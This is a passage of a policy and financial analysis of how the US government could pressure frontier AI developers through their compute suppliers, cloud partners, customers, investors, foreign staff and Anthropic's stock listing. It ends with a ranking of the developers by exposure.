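| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Unknown | Yes |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | $15 billion | Yes |

Anthropic gets much of its computing power from companies that had agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon, which excluded Anthropic. A judge has blocked Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic, but the government could still privately ask these companies to stop supplying it.

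The suppliers would have strong financial reasons to refuse. SpaceX earns nearly four times as much a year from Anthropic as it earned from the whole US government in 2025. Amazon owns roughly 9 percent of Anthropic. That stake was worth around $160 billion at the first-day closing price, which valued Anthropic at about $1.8 trillion, including shares it may still issue. If pressure reduced Anthropic's value by 10 percent, Amazon would lose about $16 billion, more than the ceiling of the shared cloud contract.

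SpaceX is the Anthropic supplier most likely to give in to government pressure. *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that either side can cancel their contract on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could stop supplying Anthropic without breaching it. SpaceX depends on the government for its launch licences. It also competes with Anthropic and could use the chips for Grok. But many training runs could finish within the notice period.

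Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude to their cloud customers, and these sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If one of them stopped, many of its customers could buy directly from Anthropic, but some would choose a different model from the same cloud because it would be easier.

OpenAI is in a similar position. It rents computing from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, all of which signed classified-network agreements. Google and xAI run their own data centres. Google also designs its own AI chips, which makes it the developer least dependent on Nvidia, but it rents extra capacity from SpaceX and relies on outside manufacturers to make its chips. Meta owns much of its capacity but buys many of its chips from Nvidia, which depends on export licences.

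A developer would find it difficult to contest informal government pressure on its suppliers. If a supplier cancelled a contract, the developer might never learn whether an official had asked for the cancellation.

### Customers, investors and foreign staff

Anthropic depends more on a few customers than on all its government contracts combined. Its five largest customers provided about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none provided more than 10 percent, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Those five, which Anthropic did not name, provided an average of about $1.7 billion each. If one of them has large federal contracts, officials could badly hurt Anthropic by making that customer worry about those contracts.

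Anthropic's customers can leave easily because most of them pay for what they use. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that usage-based sales brought in about $3.8 billion of the company's $4.6 billion revenue in 2025, and that the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of sales. If Anthropic could reliably check nationality, a letter like the one in June would give the government less leverage. It might cost the company little more than a third of the sales in the earlier calculation, because most American customers could stay.

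Investors can pressure a developer by withholding money. OpenAI was seeking funding in late 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, excluding the new money. A public threat from the government during those talks could lower the valuation or scare off an investor that needs federal approvals. Google, Meta and Microsoft earn enough from their existing businesses to depend much less on new investors.

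The share of foreign nationals on each developer's research teams is unknown, but approvals under the H-1B visa programme for skilled foreigners give some idea of how many foreign workers the large companies employ. By mid-2025 the government had approved more than 10,000 workers for Amazon that fiscal year, and more than 5,000 each for Microsoft and Meta. Most of them probably do not train frontier models.

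Officials can make these workers harder to hire. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B petitions for a year and let the Homeland Security secretary exempt companies when doing so served the national interest. The fee is small for a frontier developer, which may pay a leading researcher many times as much. The power to grant exemptions matters more, because a president could restrict visas more severely and exempt only the companies that cooperate. Such restrictions would mainly slow future hiring.

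### What the listing changes for Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, up from an offer price of $83, and closed at $97.17. The company sold 956 million shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and the founders sold another 23 million. Including $26 billion from a private sale to other companies, Anthropic itself raised about $105 billion before fees.

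This money makes Anthropic less vulnerable in the short run. The company could pay for infrastructure and computing at third-quarter levels for about five years even if it earned nothing. Those costs will rise steeply, though, since $105 billion is only about 12 percent of its computing commitments. Amodei has said he hopes to borrow in the debt markets later, and lenders could then react to government threats too.

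The private buyers included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, several of which themselves depend on export licences or CHIPS awards. The buyers' combined purchases came to between 1.4 and 2 percent of Anthropic's first-day value, depending on whether one counts shares it has yet to issue. That is too little to control the company, and the buyers matter more as suppliers than as shareholders.

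Ordinary shareholders cannot easily make Anthropic obey or defy the government either. A company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the board. At SpaceX, Musk has about 85 percent of the votes. Officials who want to influence either company need to persuade only a few people and gain little by frightening small investors.

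Shareholders can still sell, and at a market value of $1.3 trillion, a 1 percent fall in the share price costs them $13 billion, about 65 times the value of the Pentagon contract. Many employees own shares, and *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026) predicted that the listing would make thousands of people rich on paper. Employees may care more about a falling share price than they did about a contract, although some joined because of Anthropic's stance on safety. The same article cites an estimate that index funds could buy up to 30 percent of the offered shares by the end of the year. These funds generally hold shares regardless of the news, which could soften a fall.

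The listing also makes a secret settlement harder, because Anthropic now has to publish quarterly results and can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. It would have trouble hiding a government demand that significantly affected its business. Disclosing the demand could help the company if the demand looked abusive, but it could also lower the share price before anyone knew whether the government meant to act.

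The Securities and Exchange Commission gains a new way to press Anthropic. It can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days, without going to court, if it decides that investors and the public need protection. A suspension would be hard to justify if the company had disclosed its dispute honestly, and it would anger the investors it was supposed to protect. Anthropic would also keep its cash and chips.

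### Ranking the developers

This ranking compares how much the government could take from each developer, either through its own decisions or by pressing the developer's suppliers and customers. It does not account for how likely officials are to act.

| Rank | Developer | Main exposure | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | xAI | SpaceX's launches, satellites, licences and government revenue | Firm for the parent company, less so for xAI alone |
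| 2 | OpenAI | Rented computing, classified work, Gulf capacity and the need for new funding | Could change places with Anthropic |
| 3 | Anthropic | Rented computing, business customers and foreign sales | Could change places with OpenAI |
| 4 | Microsoft | Large government customers and the Gulf | Uncertain |
| 5 | Google | Government cloud work and antitrust cases | Uncertain |
| 6 | Meta | Antitrust appeal, imported chips and foreign staff | Fairly firm on contracts, weaker on everything else |

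xAI comes first because SpaceX has the most to lose and needs the government's permission for its main businesses. But no other developer could hurt the government as much by withdrawing its services. If SpaceX's AI revenue keeps growing much faster than its government work, the financial part of this exposure will shrink.

OpenAI and Anthropic rank close together because both rent their computing from government contractors. OpenAI is slightly more exposed because it still has defence work to lose, relies on a planned site in the UAE and needs more private money. The government has already taken away Anthropic's Pentagon business, and Anthropic raised its money before anyone could stop it. But Anthropic's business customers may worry more about federal contracts than the many individuals who pay for ChatGPT do. If the ranking also counted officials' willingness to act against each company,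 Anthropic would probably come first.

Microsoft may have more government revenue than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but it could lose most of that and remain very profitable. The same is true of Google, which ranks lower mainly because it makes more of its own technology. The order of Microsoft and Google is a guess, since neither company's government revenue is known. Meta could move up if it has foreign data centres or military contracts that are missing from the table.
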